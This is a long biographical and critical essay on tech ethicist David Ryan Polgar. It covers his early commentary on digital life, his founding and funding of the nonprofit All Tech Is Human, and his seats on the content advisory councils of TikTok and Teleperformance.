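# David Ryan Polgar: from attorney and college teacher to tech ethicist and founder of All Tech Is Human

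## From law and college teaching to commentary on digital life

David Ryan Polgar (born 1979 in Cooperstown, New York) is an American attorney and former college teacher who turned to commentary on technology in the early 2010s and founded the nonprofit All Tech Is Human in 2018. The organisation connects people who work on technology's effects on society and has more than 14,000 members in 115 countries, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *David Polgar*. His career is of interest mainly because he made an occupation of being a "tech ethicist", a title that no profession confers.

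Polgar uses "tech ethicist" to mean someone who examines how people use technology from ethical, legal, social and emotional angles. Unlike practising as an attorney, using the title requires no licence. He first built an audience among schools and parents on the subject of digital citizenship, which means teaching people to use technology safely, considerately and critically. The educator Mike Ribble defines it as "the norms of appropriate, responsible behavior with regard to technology use". Newton (2016) quoted that definition in *Digital Citizenship Summit Launched in West Hartford, Moves to Twitter*, a report on a conference Polgar co-founded. Polgar's own definition emphasizes the word "savvy". In the interview *Raising Digital Citizens* (2020), he wanted people to use digital tools to benefit others as well as to keep themselves from harm. He later worked in trust and safety, the work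 online platforms do to prevent abuse and harm to users.

### Law, teaching and the first columns

Polgar trained as a lawyer, and in the early 2010s he taught business law at small colleges in Connecticut. His official biography, All Tech Is Human's *David Ryan Polgar*, does not mention a law school, bar admission, firm or college, and the magazine profiles and podcast notes that introduce him as "an attorney and educator" are no more specific. The most direct reference to legal work is in the episode notes to Pondering AI's *The Case for Humanizing Technology with David Ryan Polgar*, where his path begins with "practicing law", without a place, date or field of law. The word "attorney" ordinarily implies admission to a bar, which a state register could confirm, but admission would not show whether he practised or for how long.

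It is also unclear when he stopped teaching. Notes for a podcast interview with Outlier Magazine (2015) describe him as a former college professor in February of that year, but the 2020 interview introduces him as a college professor. Most such introductions contain nearly the same sentence about an ethical, legal and emotional perspective, so he probably supplied the text himself. They are therefore weak evidence for anything except how he wanted to present his background.

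The fullest early account of Polgar by someone else is *David Ryan Polgar*, an admiring profile in Lioness Magazine from late 2014. Its writer, Natasha Zena, had heard him speak and sought him out afterwards. Zena writes that he had a column in the magazine *Seasons*, then one for Patch, a network of local news sites, which ran it throughout Connecticut. Looking over the columns, he noticed a common theme of how to get the most out of connection and still live deeply. An ebook, *Wisdom in the Age of Twitter*, followed, and he then appeared in the *Boston Globe*, the *Financial Times* and other national outlets. *Conversation in the Digital Age*, an article on the state news site CT by the Numbers, called him an award-winning columnist for *Seasons* but did not name the award.

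Polgar's specialism grew out of his earlier writing. According to the 2020 interview, his work on tech ethics and digital citizenship dates to 2012, when he began to notice how social media was changing the way people found jobs, took in news and saw the world.

Polgar thinks the law prepared him well to comment on digital life. He told Zena that legal training is "all about getting a massive amount of information" and then boiling it down until helpful patterns appear. Law students learn to pick out the few facts that decide a case, and Polgar proposed to do the same with the many stories about smartphones and social media. His fondness for analogy also reflects his legal background. Courts handle a new thing by asking which familiar thing it resembles, and Polgar has likened technology use to drinking, eating, driving and sending letters.

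Polgar later drew on his legal background when he told the software marketplace Capterra that ethics is a bellwether for where the law is headed. His example was seat belts, which cars once lacked and no law required. On this view, a business that heeds ethical objections early may avoid legal trouble later. The argument appeals to self-interest and is a sensible one to put to a client, but it gives a company no reason to act on an objection that lawmakers are likely to ignore.

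### Mental obesity and tech balance

Polgar called the pattern he found in the early 2010s "mental obesity". He gave a talk under that name at a TEDx event, a TED-style conference organised by local volunteers, and repeated the argument in interviews through 2014 and 2015.

Polgar argues that people evolved to collect information when it was finite, and that they keep collecting it now that the supply is in effect infinite. They never spend the time on reflection that would turn what they have collected into knowledge. Unlike overeating, taking in too much information has no visible effect, he told Outlier Magazine, so people notice only that they feel full and overwhelmed. They become worse at creative and critical thinking, which both need stretches of time without new information, so he said it is good to be bored now and then.

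Polgar also commented on how texting affects conversation. People who give offence face to face see it at once and have to answer for it, while people who receive a text can decide whether, when and how to reply. Polgar told Zena that people prefer texting because it gives them this power, and that once they are used to it, they struggle in live conversation, where they lack it. By May 2016, when he joined a panel on the subject in Hartford, he was putting the same worry in terms of manners, saying that people had adopted the technology faster than they could adjust their norms or etiquette.

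Polgar recommended balance, and he was impatient with anyone who thought he was telling people to give up technology. When audiences asked whether it was ironic for him to have Facebook and Twitter accounts, he said it was not, because a personal trainer does not tell people to stop eating. He expected people to come to view technology much as he viewed alcohol, as neither simply good nor simply bad but something to use responsibly. He thought willpower alone would fail, so he advised people to change their surroundings by telling others that they would be out of reach for a couple of hours, walking without the phone, or buying an old-fashioned alarm clock. He also devised a "Mental Food Plate", a guide to a balanced intake of information. In The Social Network Show's *Neither Unplugged nor Overplugged be* (2015), he defined "overplugged" as being so plugged in that one may lose one's grip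 on the rest of life. He and David Greenfield, a psychologist who runs a centre for internet addiction in West Hartford, wrote about the problem on a website of the same name.

Polgar was not alone in comparing information to food. Zena credits him with coining "mental obesity", and perhaps he did, but Clay Johnson's book *The Information Diet*, which Farnam Street's *There is No Such Thing as Information Overload* summarises, also likens too much information to too much junk food. Johnson denies that information overload exists and blames how people consume information. Polgar wavers on whether the amount is the problem. He told Zena that the move from a finite to an infinite supply was to blame, but according to the Outlier notes, he said the problem was retention, not the amount. The two views are compatible if abundance merely exposes an old habit of collecting, though he did not spell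 that out.

A bigger difficulty is that mental obesity, unlike obesity, has no measure. The body also stores surplus food as fat, whereas people forget most of what they scroll past. Without the metaphor, the claim is that hours spent collecting information are hours not spent thinking. This claim about time may well be true of many people, but it would need evidence about what they do with the hours they get back.

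The evidence he offered was thin. In the Lioness interview he cited one study in which heavy viewers of reality television had less empathy, and another, which he himself called controversial, in which heavy users of social media were less happy. He named no researcher, sample or measure for either. He explained the second finding by "Instagram Envy", the constant comparison of one's own life with other people's, and illustrated it with a man who is pleased with his new car until he sees a celebrity's Maserati. The mechanism is plausible. But a correlation of this kind is just as compatible with unhappy people spending more time online, and an anecdote about a car does not decide between the two. (The most striking number in the profile, a forecast that Americans would take in about fifteen and a half hours of media a day by 2015, was Zena's addition, from the researcher James E. Short. It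 measures exposure, and has no bearing on whether the exposure does harm.)

Polgar later wrote an article, listed on his Big Think contributor page, *David Ryan Polgar*, about Danish research in which a week away from Facebook raised people's life satisfaction and positive emotions. A study of people who stop using something gives better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of heavy users. Still, participants in such a study know they are taking a break and may expect to feel better, and a week is short. The finding also concerns abstinence, which Polgar told audiences he was not recommending. It does not show whether moderate use is better than heavy use, or where moderate use ends.

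### Earning a living from the subject

Polgar had several sources of income. According to the Outlier notes, corporations and startups hired him to analyse their businesses "from every angle". In 2014 and 2015 his main job was communications director at one of them, Co-Pilot Family of New Haven, Connecticut, which made a free parental-control app for phones. With the app installed on both the parent's and the child's phones, the parent could open a dashboard showing which apps the child had, how often the child used the phone and how much battery it had left. Parent and child could also exchange messages through the app.

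"This is not a spying tool," Polgar told Zena, because the child knows that the app is there. That answers the concern about secrecy, but not the objection that a child may know about surveillance and be unable to refuse it. By his own description, the family decides how much freedom to allow, and in most families that means the parents. He said openly that the company had hired him to generate content because parents wanted guidance. The job gave him a commercial interest in the subject of his commentary. While he worked there, he published advice under titles such as "Is Your Family Overplugged?", and the company aimed its product at the same worried parents. Nothing suggests that he hid the connection, and podcast hosts mention the job alongside his other credentials. In February 2015 he expected massive growth at Co-Pilot Family, but the notices of his appearances in 2016 do not mention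 the company.

His next known role inside a company was in trust and safety at Friendbase, a social messaging platform. The Big Think page that lists the role gives neither dates nor duties, so it is unclear whether he wrote the rules, handled complaints or advised from outside. The work differed from that of Co-Pilot Family, which gave parents a way to monitor what their children did on other companies' products, because he was now working for the company that ran the product.

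For Big Think, a website of popular essays, he wrote about topics in the news, including France's "right to disconnect" from work email, the filtering of social media feeds, digitally revived film stars and a legal fight over the word "milk". He was also a paid speaker who wanted to do more speaking, and he had given three TEDx talks by the middle of 2016. He and the comedian Joe Leonardo hosted *Funny as Tech*, a podcast and live show about difficult questions in technology, at a New York comedy theatre. Teaching remained a good part of his work after he left the classroom. Worth's *David Ryan Polgar*, a short profile written after All Tech Is Human was founded, lists a digital citizenship class for adults on the teaching site Skillshare and a collection of tech ethics material for college students with the publisher Cengage.

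The labels for Polgar changed as his work did. In 2014 and 2015 he was called a "digital lifestyle expert" at least as often as a "tech ethicist", and the older phrase suits advice such as buying an alarm clock. When Art of Humanity (2017) interviewed him, the hosts used only "tech ethicist".

### From users to designers

In February 2015 Polgar held that technology is neither good nor bad, and that everything depends on how people use it. If that were entirely true, there would be little reason to question the people who make it. In 2014 he had drawn only a lesson about moderation from his comparison with alcohol. But the comparison also suggests that makers deserve scrutiny, because societies license sellers, set a minimum age and tax alcohol as well as asking people to drink moderately.

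One of his talks from that period did look beyond the user, to whether a technology should be built at all. At TEDx Springfield, in Massachusetts, he spoke about services that promise to keep a person communicating after death, a theme he also set out in an essay, Lioness Magazine's *How To Be Human*. LivesOn, a British company, offered to go on tweeting in a dead customer's voice. Eterni.me planned an avatar, based on the person's writing and life experiences, with which the living could hold video calls. Polgar granted that the temptation was real, but he objected that anyone who accepts the avatar's words as authentic treats a person as a pattern that a program can reproduce, and so loses the particular person they were missing. He described human beings as "more complicated than code," a belief he stated without arguing for it. He also distinguished between what we can do with technology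 and what we should do. Advice about balance could not answer such a question, and the form of the question matters for his later career.

The Digital Citizenship Summit brought Polgar somewhat closer to the people who build technology. He founded it with Marialice Curran, an education professor at the University of Saint Joseph in West Hartford, which hosted the first summit on October 3, 2015. More than 220 people came, some from as far away as California. In CyberWise's *The Biggest Challenge Facing Digital Citizenship* (2015), he said that teachers, parents, students, industry and nonprofits all cared about the subject but were failing to work together, even though the internet made it easy to reach one another. The summit's purpose was still largely to educate young people. Polgar told Newton (2015), in *Inaugural 'Digital Citizenship Summit' To Be Held in West Hartford*, that tweets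 gone bad and inappropriate pictures showed a real need for education about the misuse of technology.

For 2016 the founders announced a move to Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco, which brought a platform into the conversation as host. But the concerns Polgar listed beforehand were smartphones in classrooms, civility, the permanence of online posts, and telling true from false online. Almost all of these are for users and schools to manage. He did not list how Twitter ranked posts or what it rewarded. In July 2017, the year of his essay "All Tech Is Human", the topics of his Art of Humanity interview still included a call for people to reassert themselves and "behave like adults".

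The 2020 interview, which he gave three months after joining a council of outside experts advising TikTok, reads quite differently. He now thought that because platforms amplify, it was wrong to compare a social media company to the post office, which nobody blames for a nasty letter. He likened social media to a public square where each person holds a microphone set to a different volume, and the company can turn any of them up, down or off. He recalled a father whose Facebook feed kept showing him pictures of his daughter, who had just died. The father could not have prevented this through self-discipline, because someone at the company had decided that old photographs should come back.

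In the same conversation, Polgar, though an attorney, misdescribed Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. He said it protects companies so long as they act as neutral platforms. The statute contains no such condition, and it expressly protects companies that remove material in good faith. The error matters to his argument that the public wanted platforms to moderate more while the law still treated them as neutral carriers, because the law left them freer to moderate than he suggested. It does not affect his complaint that platforms should be more open with the public about how they moderated.

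Polgar held that users shared responsibility for the web. He said a better web needs responsible companies, educated parents and citizens, informed politicians and a press that scrutinises corporate behaviour, just as safe driving takes more than a well-made car. This spreads the duty much more widely than his personal trainer idea of 2014. It also makes it harder to say who has failed when something goes wrong, and he gave no rule for dividing the blame. On the podcast "Fast Forward with Tech 2025", he returned to the driving comparison, saying that the task was "changing the rules of the road" and that ethical thinking was only part of it.

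Polgar told Capterra that if he could start his career over, he would be more assertive in advising businesses to consider ethics. The Pondering AI notes include his slogan about who gets to decide what a technology does, "no application without representation", which adapts the American colonists' complaint about taxes.

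## Founding and building All Tech Is Human

Polgar's complaint that the public has no say in the technology it lives with became the founding idea of All Tech Is Human. The organisation takes its name from an essay he published on Medium in 2017. In *The Story of All Tech Is Human*, his history of the organisation, Polgar explains that the phrase rejects the idea that technology is outside human control. It denies technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. If people's decisions shape every product, different decisions could have produced a different product, and the people who made the decisions are responsible for the result.

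Polgar also writes that from 2012 he wanted to persuade people that technology is not neutral. But in February 2015 he held that everything depended on how people used technology, so he was probably attributing a later belief to his earlier self.

### The first events and the first guide

A talent agency had outlined a future of book deals and rising speaking fees for Polgar, and he had worked on a pitch for a television programme. But he decided that the field did not need another "lone wolf thought leader" and would gain more from a community. The Digital Citizenship Summit had shown him that he was good at bringing together groups that seldom met. He also remembered being an outsider. At one of his first talks on technology and society, a man asked him for help with a computer and an entrepreneur wanted tips on search rankings.

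All Tech Is Human grew out of a panel Polgar organised in March 2018 on the conflicting interests of technology companies and their users. A few days before the event, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. One of his panellists, the CNN correspondent Laurie Segall, interviewed Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the day before the panel.

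Interest in the panel persuaded Polgar to try something larger. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, offered him a space for 200 people that autumn. Paula Goldman at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm set up by eBay's founder, noticed his LinkedIn post about the plan, and her colleague Yoav Schlesinger supported the event. "All Tech Is Human: a Summit on Ethical Tech" sold out quickly. The speakers included the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff and Sherine Kazim, who is now the organisation's executive director.

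Omidyar then gave a small sum for four gatherings in 2019, two in New York and one each in San Francisco and Seattle. At all five events, Polgar writes, people told him they wanted to help but did not know whether someone with their background belonged, or how to find others like them. He proposed a guide to the field's organisations and careers. A prominent funder he does not name told him nobody needed one.

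By the summer of 2020 the pandemic had ended in-person events, but Polgar still made the first Responsible Tech Guide, with help from volunteers, and it came out that September. He laid it out himself in the design program Canva over two days of continuous work, despite what he calls a "very shaky grasp on graphic design". He concludes that one should trust a community over people in "insulated spaces". The guide found readers, but he had heard the demand for it from people who came to his events, who were the most likely to want it.

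Polgar worked unpaid for three years and nearly quit, according to Greg Epstein, who profiled the organisation in *The rise of the tech ethics congregation* for MIT Technology Review in August 2023. In his own, milder account, Polgar writes that the funder's rejection made him wonder whether he was on the right path. The Ford Foundation gave $300,000 in core support, which pays an organisation's general costs, for the two years from June 2021. The grant was modest, at $150,000 a year for two salaries and all other costs, but it let a volunteer effort employ its first two full-time staff, Polgar and Rebekah Tweed. Michelle Shevin, the Ford officer who backed the project, called it "the center of gravity" of the movement.

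(Accounts differ on where all this began. CT by the Numbers places the launch in Greater Hartford, while others give New York. Polgar did much of the early work from Connecticut and moved to Manhattan full-time in May 2021.)

### Responsible Tech and the three faults

The guide helped establish "Responsible Tech" as a name for the field. In Jones's *Interview With David Ryan Polgar* (2021), published by Forbes, Polgar defined Responsible Tech as the movement to reduce technology's harms, diversify the "tech pipeline" (the routes by which people come to work in technology) and align technology with the public interest. All Tech Is Human also uses the name for the jobs and organisations that serve these aims.

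Polgar distinguished Responsible Tech from "tech for good", which centres on promoting technologies that benefit humanity. An app that helps a food bank share out supplies would be tech for good, whereas making an ordinary social media feed less harmful would be Responsible Tech. The distinction is useful because most technology has no charitable purpose, but funders have not always adopted it. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists a 2022 grant to help All Tech Is Human bring about change in "the tech for good field".

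"The public interest" is harder to define. Polgar told Jones that no possible future would make everyone happy. He cited Apple's attempt in 2021 to tackle child sexual abuse images, which put people who wanted to stop the images from spreading at odds with people who feared for privacy. He wanted more of the public to take part in such decisions, but that doesn't settle what a company should do when people disagree, as they did about Apple.

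All Tech Is Human's biography of Polgar lists three problems he set out to fix. Society responds too slowly to new technology. It makes little use of what researchers, companies, civil society groups and thousands of individuals already know. Too few kinds of people take part in decisions, so the decisions miss values and trade-offs that others would have noticed.

Polgar is careful not to ask for delay. He told Jones that Americans dislike barriers to innovation and that the goal should be to think about consequences faster. This position is convenient for someone who wants companies to take part, because no company has to hold back a product. It is also the weakest part of his diagnosis. People who already know each other can discuss a new product sooner, but a law, a court case or a study of long-term effects still takes years. When society is waiting for one of these, someone still has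 to decide whether to hold back the product in the meantime.

His argument about unused knowledge is stronger. In an interview for *Challenging Silicon Valley's Tech Determinism*, from NYU's Alliance for Public Interest Technology, he recalled introducing two researchers at NYU who had never met, though they were working on identical misinformation projects with the same funders. A large network can plainly make such introductions, which take little effort and may prevent a good deal of duplicated work.

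Polgar would rather broaden the narrow mix of people who build technology than reform those who already build it. He said it is "much easier to upskill an individual in technical skills" than to alter someone's disposition. He thinks technologists tend to be problem solvers and companies also need "problem finders", who may come from law, philosophy or painting. He also complained to Jones that the public tends to ignore people who were right about social media from the start and listen to insiders who were wrong, then had an awakening and went on a "redemption tour".

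He offered no evidence for the claim about disposition, which assumes that the newcomers will keep theirs after a company hires them. Polgar told Jones that the platforms lack the incentives to change, because they serve both profit and society. A philosopher who works for a company faces the same incentives as its engineers. Hiring a wider range of people should therefore help more when a team has overlooked a harm than when the company knows about the harm and makes money from it.

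### How the organisation works

All Tech Is Human draws technologists, academics, artists, designers, students and attorneys. Its main meeting place is a group on the messaging service Slack. People apply to join, and Polgar says he has gone through more than 12,000 applications himself because they show him how people feel about technology and what they are struggling with. Members also meet at mixers and summits and take part in livestreams. The 2021 online summit drew 1,222 people from 60 countries, according to All Tech Is Human's announcement of its first large grants.

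Working groups of members have also written reports on improving social media and on the business case for AI ethics. In late 2021, a group of 150 was studying how digital spaces could better fit the experiences people want to have.

Much of All Tech Is Human's other work is careers advice. The Responsible Tech Guide shows newcomers who works in the field and where, and a job board lists openings. A mentoring scheme began as a pilot in 2021, when the organisation also had student ambassadors at 60 universities. All Tech Is Human now offers four courses on LinkedIn Learning for people who want to work in responsible AI or AI governance. It also keeps a talent pool and planned to do more in 2026 to match people in the pool with employers.

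These services are meant to change technology through the people they bring into it. A law student might find the guide, join the Slack group, meet someone at a mixer and eventually take a job in AI ethics or trust and safety, then raise a problem there that colleagues would have missed. With enough such hires, the makeup of the industry changes. Each step is plausible, but some people will drop out at every one, and the outcome depends on whether employers are willing to listen.

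Polgar sees building this community as the first stage of his plan. In the second, which he says is now beginning, the network would inform and influence people with power in government, industry, academia and civil society. He divides work on any social problem into awareness, research and solutions, and says that All Tech Is Human concentrates on solutions because society often gets stuck at that point. Yet panels, guides and white papers mostly serve awareness and research. The organization's partnership with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights the sexual abuse of children, is a better example of a solution. Together they led technology companies in promoting "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI.

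### Size and results

All Tech Is Human has grown quickly by every available count. The organisation reported more than 2,000 people in its Slack group in late 2021, and Epstein put the group at over 5,000 in August 2023. The organisation's team page now advertises a Slack group of "over 10K members across 100+ countries". The highest figure, 14,000 members, comes from the SXSW London biography, a kind of text that speakers usually supply themselves. It is unclear whether that figure counts only people in the Slack group. If it does, the group has nearly tripled since August 2023.

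None of these numbers shows how many people are active. Someone who joined in 2021, read a few messages and never came back may still count as a member. When Polgar writes of "tens of thousands of people" in his history of the organisation, he must be counting a wider group, perhaps including newsletter readers and event attendees.

There is much less evidence of results than of demand. All Tech Is Human's review of 2025 lists its guides, courses, mixers and job board, but not how many people found work through them. Because so much of the programme is careers advice, job placements would be the natural measure, and even a rough survey of members would help. Polgar says the first guide brought new people into the field and led to new organisations, but he names none of them. The plan's aim is to change products, and a placement figure would not show whether the people placed had changed any.

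### Who pays

In late 2021 All Tech Is Human announced more than $650,000 in funding. The Ford grant and $250,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made up $550,000 of it. The rest came from the Susan Crown Exchange and perhaps from Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's investment company, which All Tech Is Human also named as a backer in the announcement.

The McGovern Foundation then gave $300,000 in each of the next three years, bringing its total to $1.15 million, nearly four times the Ford grant. Its grants up to 2023 supported the organisation's general capacity, while the 2024 grant was for promoting responsible AI through corporate partnerships, policy resources and events in several cities. The foundation lists no grant to All Tech Is Human for 2025 or 2026. More recent supporters include the Siegel Family Endowment, which has named the organisation as a grantee, and companies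 such as Google, Microsoft and Pinterest, which sponsored its 2026 summit.

All Tech Is Human is a project within a larger charity, its fiscal sponsor. The sponsor receives the donations and takes legal responsibility for the project, which does not need to become a charity itself. The Hopewell Fund was the first sponsor, and the Social Science Research Council had taken over by 2024. Many small nonprofits work this way, but their finances are hard to follow because the sponsor's tax return covers all of its projects together. ProPublica's *Hopewell Fund*, which draws on those returns, lists revenue of $208 million for 2024. That total does not show All Tech Is Human's budget or what it pays Polgar.

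### The big tent and its critic

Polgar calls his approach a "big tent strategy", open to anyone with a stake in technology, whatever their politics or employer. He told NYU's Alliance for Public Interest Technology that he avoids holding events at universities because people there start to use "ten-cent words" and newcomers feel out of place. He had already learned from *Funny as Tech* that the venue affects how people speak, as guests on a comedy theatre's stage dropped their talking points and said what they felt. New York also suits his approach. He said an activist at one of his gatherings there may find herself in a room with a *New York Times* writer, a student and a billionaire investor.

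This approach is also why Polgar prefers convening people to advocacy. He told Jones that companies, politicians and the public were blaming one another, which got in the way of solving anything. An organisation that campaigned against the companies would lose the participation of their employees, who know most about how the products work and are best placed to change them. It would probably lose some of its job listings too.

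All Tech Is Human describes itself as a "trusted, neutral convener", but Polgar has taken a side on the main question. In his history of the organisation, he writes that people are driving technology in an "anti-human direction", and that talk of its having no driver is a marketing ploy to escape moral responsibility. He declines to say which companies he means.

Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, likened All Tech Is Human to a congregation and was interested in it partly because it gave people somewhere to belong. But he doubted it could hold powerful companies to account. It had taken money from technology fortunes. In May 2022 a speaker from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had gone unchallenged, and a panellist that September came from a company-funded lab. Polgar and his team kept control of decisions.

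The lab's funding is the weakest of these points, because much technology research has some company money behind it. The more important questions are whether the audience knew about the funding and whether it affected what the panellist said. The unchallenged speaker is more serious, because a company gains a good deal when its speaker gets a respectful hearing and no hard questions. A big tent is worth having if the people in it question each other, and an event's organizers can make sure somebody does.

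Epstein was partly right about the fortunes. Omidyar's money came from eBay, French Gates's from Microsoft, and Patrick McGovern's from computer magazines and market research, but Ford's came from cars. A foundation with an old technology fortune has no product to defend, and its interests may be quite different from those of the company that made its founder rich. Sponsorship by Google and Microsoft themselves is a more direct form of dependence, and on this point Epstein's worry has more force now than when he wrote.

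His point about decisions applies one of Polgar's own principles to the organisation. Polgar holds that people affected by technology should have a say in decisions about it, and he distrusts reliance on a few thought leaders. Members of All Tech Is Human can write its reports and speak at its events, but Polgar and a small staff run it.

Polgar told Epstein that he feared co-option himself, meaning that companies would draw the organisation in and use its good name. The admission was fair, particularly from a man who also sat on an advisory council at TikTok, and it shows that he was not naive about the risk. His case for the big tent explains why someone from Meta was invited to speak. But neither that case nor his fear of co-option explains why nobody challenged the speaker, and neither gives members any power over decisions. His fear doesn't protect the organisation, but a cap on company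 money would offer some protection, as would seats for elected members or a rule that every company speaker must take questions from a critic.

All Tech Is Human thanks its summit sponsors by name on its home page but does not say how much each one paid. It also recommends Epstein's article there, describing it as a piece about the organisation's growing community.

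## Advising TikTok and other companies

In March 2020, TikTok appointed Polgar to its new Content Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts who would advise the app's American leaders on content moderation. Content moderation means deciding which user posts to remove, limit or allow, and enforcing those decisions. At TikTok, software does much of this work, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The software checks each video's images, sound and text before the video appears. It deletes clear violations and sends doubtful cases to human moderators, who also review videos that are becoming popular and decide appeals. Limiting a post often means keeping it out of the For You feed, the app's stream of recommended videos. For example, TikTok may allow a clip about gambling to stay on the app but not recommend it.

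A panel that met a few times a year could hardly judge individual posts, so its members could only hope to influence TikTok's rules and how the company enforced them.

### Why TikTok wanted outside advisers

TikTok was popular and politically exposed in early 2020. It belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing company, and some American lawmakers suspected it of censoring posts for the Chinese government. ByteDance also faced a US national security inquiry into TikTok's handling of user data, as Qu reported in *TikTok recruits experts for new content advisory council amid US scrutiny*. The company responded with several measures at once. It promised to finish moving its moderation team out of China within a few weeks, and to open a centre in Los Angeles where outsiders could see how it moderated. (The pandemic delayed the opening, and TikTok offered virtual tours instead.)

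The council was part of the same effort. TikTok had prepared it with the law firm K&L Gates, whose team included two former congressmen, the Democrat Bart Gordon and the Republican Jeff Denham. Both praised the council in the announcement, which suggests that Congress was one of its intended audiences. The council could still have influenced TikTok, since a company under pressure has more reason than usual to listen to advice.

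On March 18, 2020, TikTok's US general manager named the seven founding members of its Content Advisory Council (Pappas, 2020, *Introducing the TikTok Content Advisory Council*). The chair was Dawn Nunziato, a George Washington University law professor who specialises in free speech. Hany Farid of Berkeley was an authority on faked images and video, and Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami worked on law, technology and discrimination. Vicki Harrison, a Stanford social worker, knew about young people's mental health, and Dan Schnur, who taught in California, knew about political communication. Rob Atkinson came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Polgar represented All Tech Is Human, and Pappas called him "a leading voice in tech ethics, digital citizenship" and aligning technology with society's interests.

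Polgar's colleagues on TikTok's council came from universities and an established think tank, while All Tech Is Human was still a small volunteer effort, so the seat considerably raised his standing. When the professional network TheBridge profiled him around January 2021, his entry for "current job" listed both the council and All Tech Is Human. A news report on the council in The Express Tribune called him a "tech ethicist" without explaining the term.

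### What the council could do

The council was to meet TikTok's US leaders every few months, according to GW Law's *Nunziato Named Chair of TikTok Advisory Council* (2020). The first meeting, planned for the end of March 2020, was to cover misinformation and election interference, and later meetings were to cover child safety, hate speech and bullying. TikTok had already banned political advertising and begun working with fact-checkers. Pappas wanted the experts to assess such measures and propose others.

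The members could only give advice. Pappas invited their "unvarnished views", but TikTok made all the decisions, and she did not promise to publish their recommendations or explain why TikTok rejected any. She also did not say whether TikTok would pay them, and there appears to be no public record of any payment. There also appears to be no public record of their advice or of a policy change that TikTok credits to the council, so outsiders cannot tell whether the council changed much in private.

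A paid adviser can be honest, but because Polgar was also commenting in the press about social media, readers would have had reason to want to know whether he was paid for his advice.

All seven founding members joined as experts. When the livestreaming site Twitch formed a council of eight two months later, it included experienced users as well as specialists in safety and bullying, according to The Star's *Amazon's livestreaming platform Twitch announces safety advisory council* (2020). TikTok later gave a Ghanaian video creator a seat on its council for sub-Saharan Africa. Polgar's slogan "no application without representation" would fit the Twitch arrangement better. People who depend on an app for their audience or income know things about its rules that a law professor may not. Still, a few users chosen by a company are hardly representatives, because other users can neither elect nor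 remove them.

### Later changes, and whether the council survives

TikTok expected the council to grow to about a dozen members. By about 2021 it had nine, still including Polgar, according to a list on TikTok's transparency page. The newcomers were Dorothy Espelage, a professor of education at the University of North Carolina, and Mutale Nkonde, who held fellowships at Harvard and Stanford.

In 2025 TikTok added three people to its council, which by then had eight members. Two of the three had conservative or libertarian backgrounds. A panel on speech rules should probably include people who distrust such rules, and the change fits Polgar's preference for bringing together people who disagree. The timing also suited TikTok. Congress had passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the app's US business or face a ban, and President Trump was repeatedly delaying its enforcement. TikTok's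 motive is not known, but a company that picks its own advisers can change the panel's political makeup whenever it likes.

On January 22, 2026, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a new company majority-owned by Americans, took over as the provider of TikTok in the United States. Its three managing investors, the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX, each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. The new company has "decision-making authority for trust and safety policies and content moderation", according to its founding announcement. The announcement covers outside security audits and transparency reports, but not the Content Advisory Council.

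Even the new company's control of moderation is not fully clear. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained in a letter to its chief executive, Adam Presser, that the company had disclosed little about its safeguards. ByteDance licenses its algorithm to the joint venture, and Markey asked whether the licence also covers content moderation functions. If it does, a council advising the American company might be discussing rules that partly depend on ByteDance's software.

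The evidence on whether the council still exists is mixed:

- In its April 2026 report to California, the joint venture wrote that it consults "our regional Advisory Councils". This may not include the American one. Music In Africa's *TikTok launches sub-Saharan Africa Safety Advisory Council* counts nine regional safety councils and lists the US Content Advisory Council separately. The report also covers the last half of 2025, before the new company took over, so the phrase may be left over from an earlier version.
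- EPIC's *Dawn Nunziato*, a biography on the website of a privacy organisation, has her "currently" chairing the council, but it is undated.
- An automated tracker of companies' terms logged the removal of a sentence about Advisory Councils from TikTok's Community Guidelines on July 14, 2026. The tracker's entry, ConductAtlas' *External Advisory Council Engagement* (2026), also counts no changes to the same sentence, so it is a poor basis for any conclusion.
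- The joint venture announced its plans for the midterm elections in October 2026. The four priorities that Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok outlines US election preparations*, listed were data security, deceptive behaviour, reliable information and the protection of political accounts. Outside advice was not among them, although election interference had been the council's very first subject.

None of this amounts to an announcement that the council has closed, and it may be continuing quietly. But the joint venture does not appear to have published a list of its members. The streaming company Spotify, by contrast, updated the public list for its own safety council in June 2026. (Franks is on that one too.)

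It is also unclear whether Polgar is still on the council. All Tech Is Human's biography of him still listed him as a member in July 2026, but it also called a film from 2022 "recently-released", so it may be out of date. The 2021 list had nine names and the council had eight members just before the 2025 additions, so at least one person had left, and it could have been Polgar. According to his speaker biography from Brain Bar, a festival in Budapest, he spent four years on the council, which suggests he left in about 2024. His more recent SXSW London biography doesn't mention the council, though short biographies leave out many things. He served from March 2020 until at least 2021, and probably until about 2024.

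### Teleperformance, a documentary and earlier posts

Polgar also held a less public seat on the Trust & Safety Advisory Council of Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that runs call centres and other services for businesses. The company supplies social media platforms with content moderators and helps clients write their rules and prepare for new regulation. The council first met on July 10, 2023, in Santa Clara, California, to discuss regulation, generative AI's effect on harmful content, and the wellbeing of moderators, according to Teleperformance (2023).

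Eleven people sat on Teleperformance's council in 2024, including Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA scholar known for her research on moderators' work; Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation; and the head of ActiveFence, a company that sells tools for finding harmful content. Teleperformance has published a review of child safety policy that it developed with the council and an article with the council's suggestions for detecting AI-generated content. That is more than there is to read from TikTok's council. But both publications are about problems outside the company, and neither shows whether the advisers changed how Teleperformance treats its staff or does its work.

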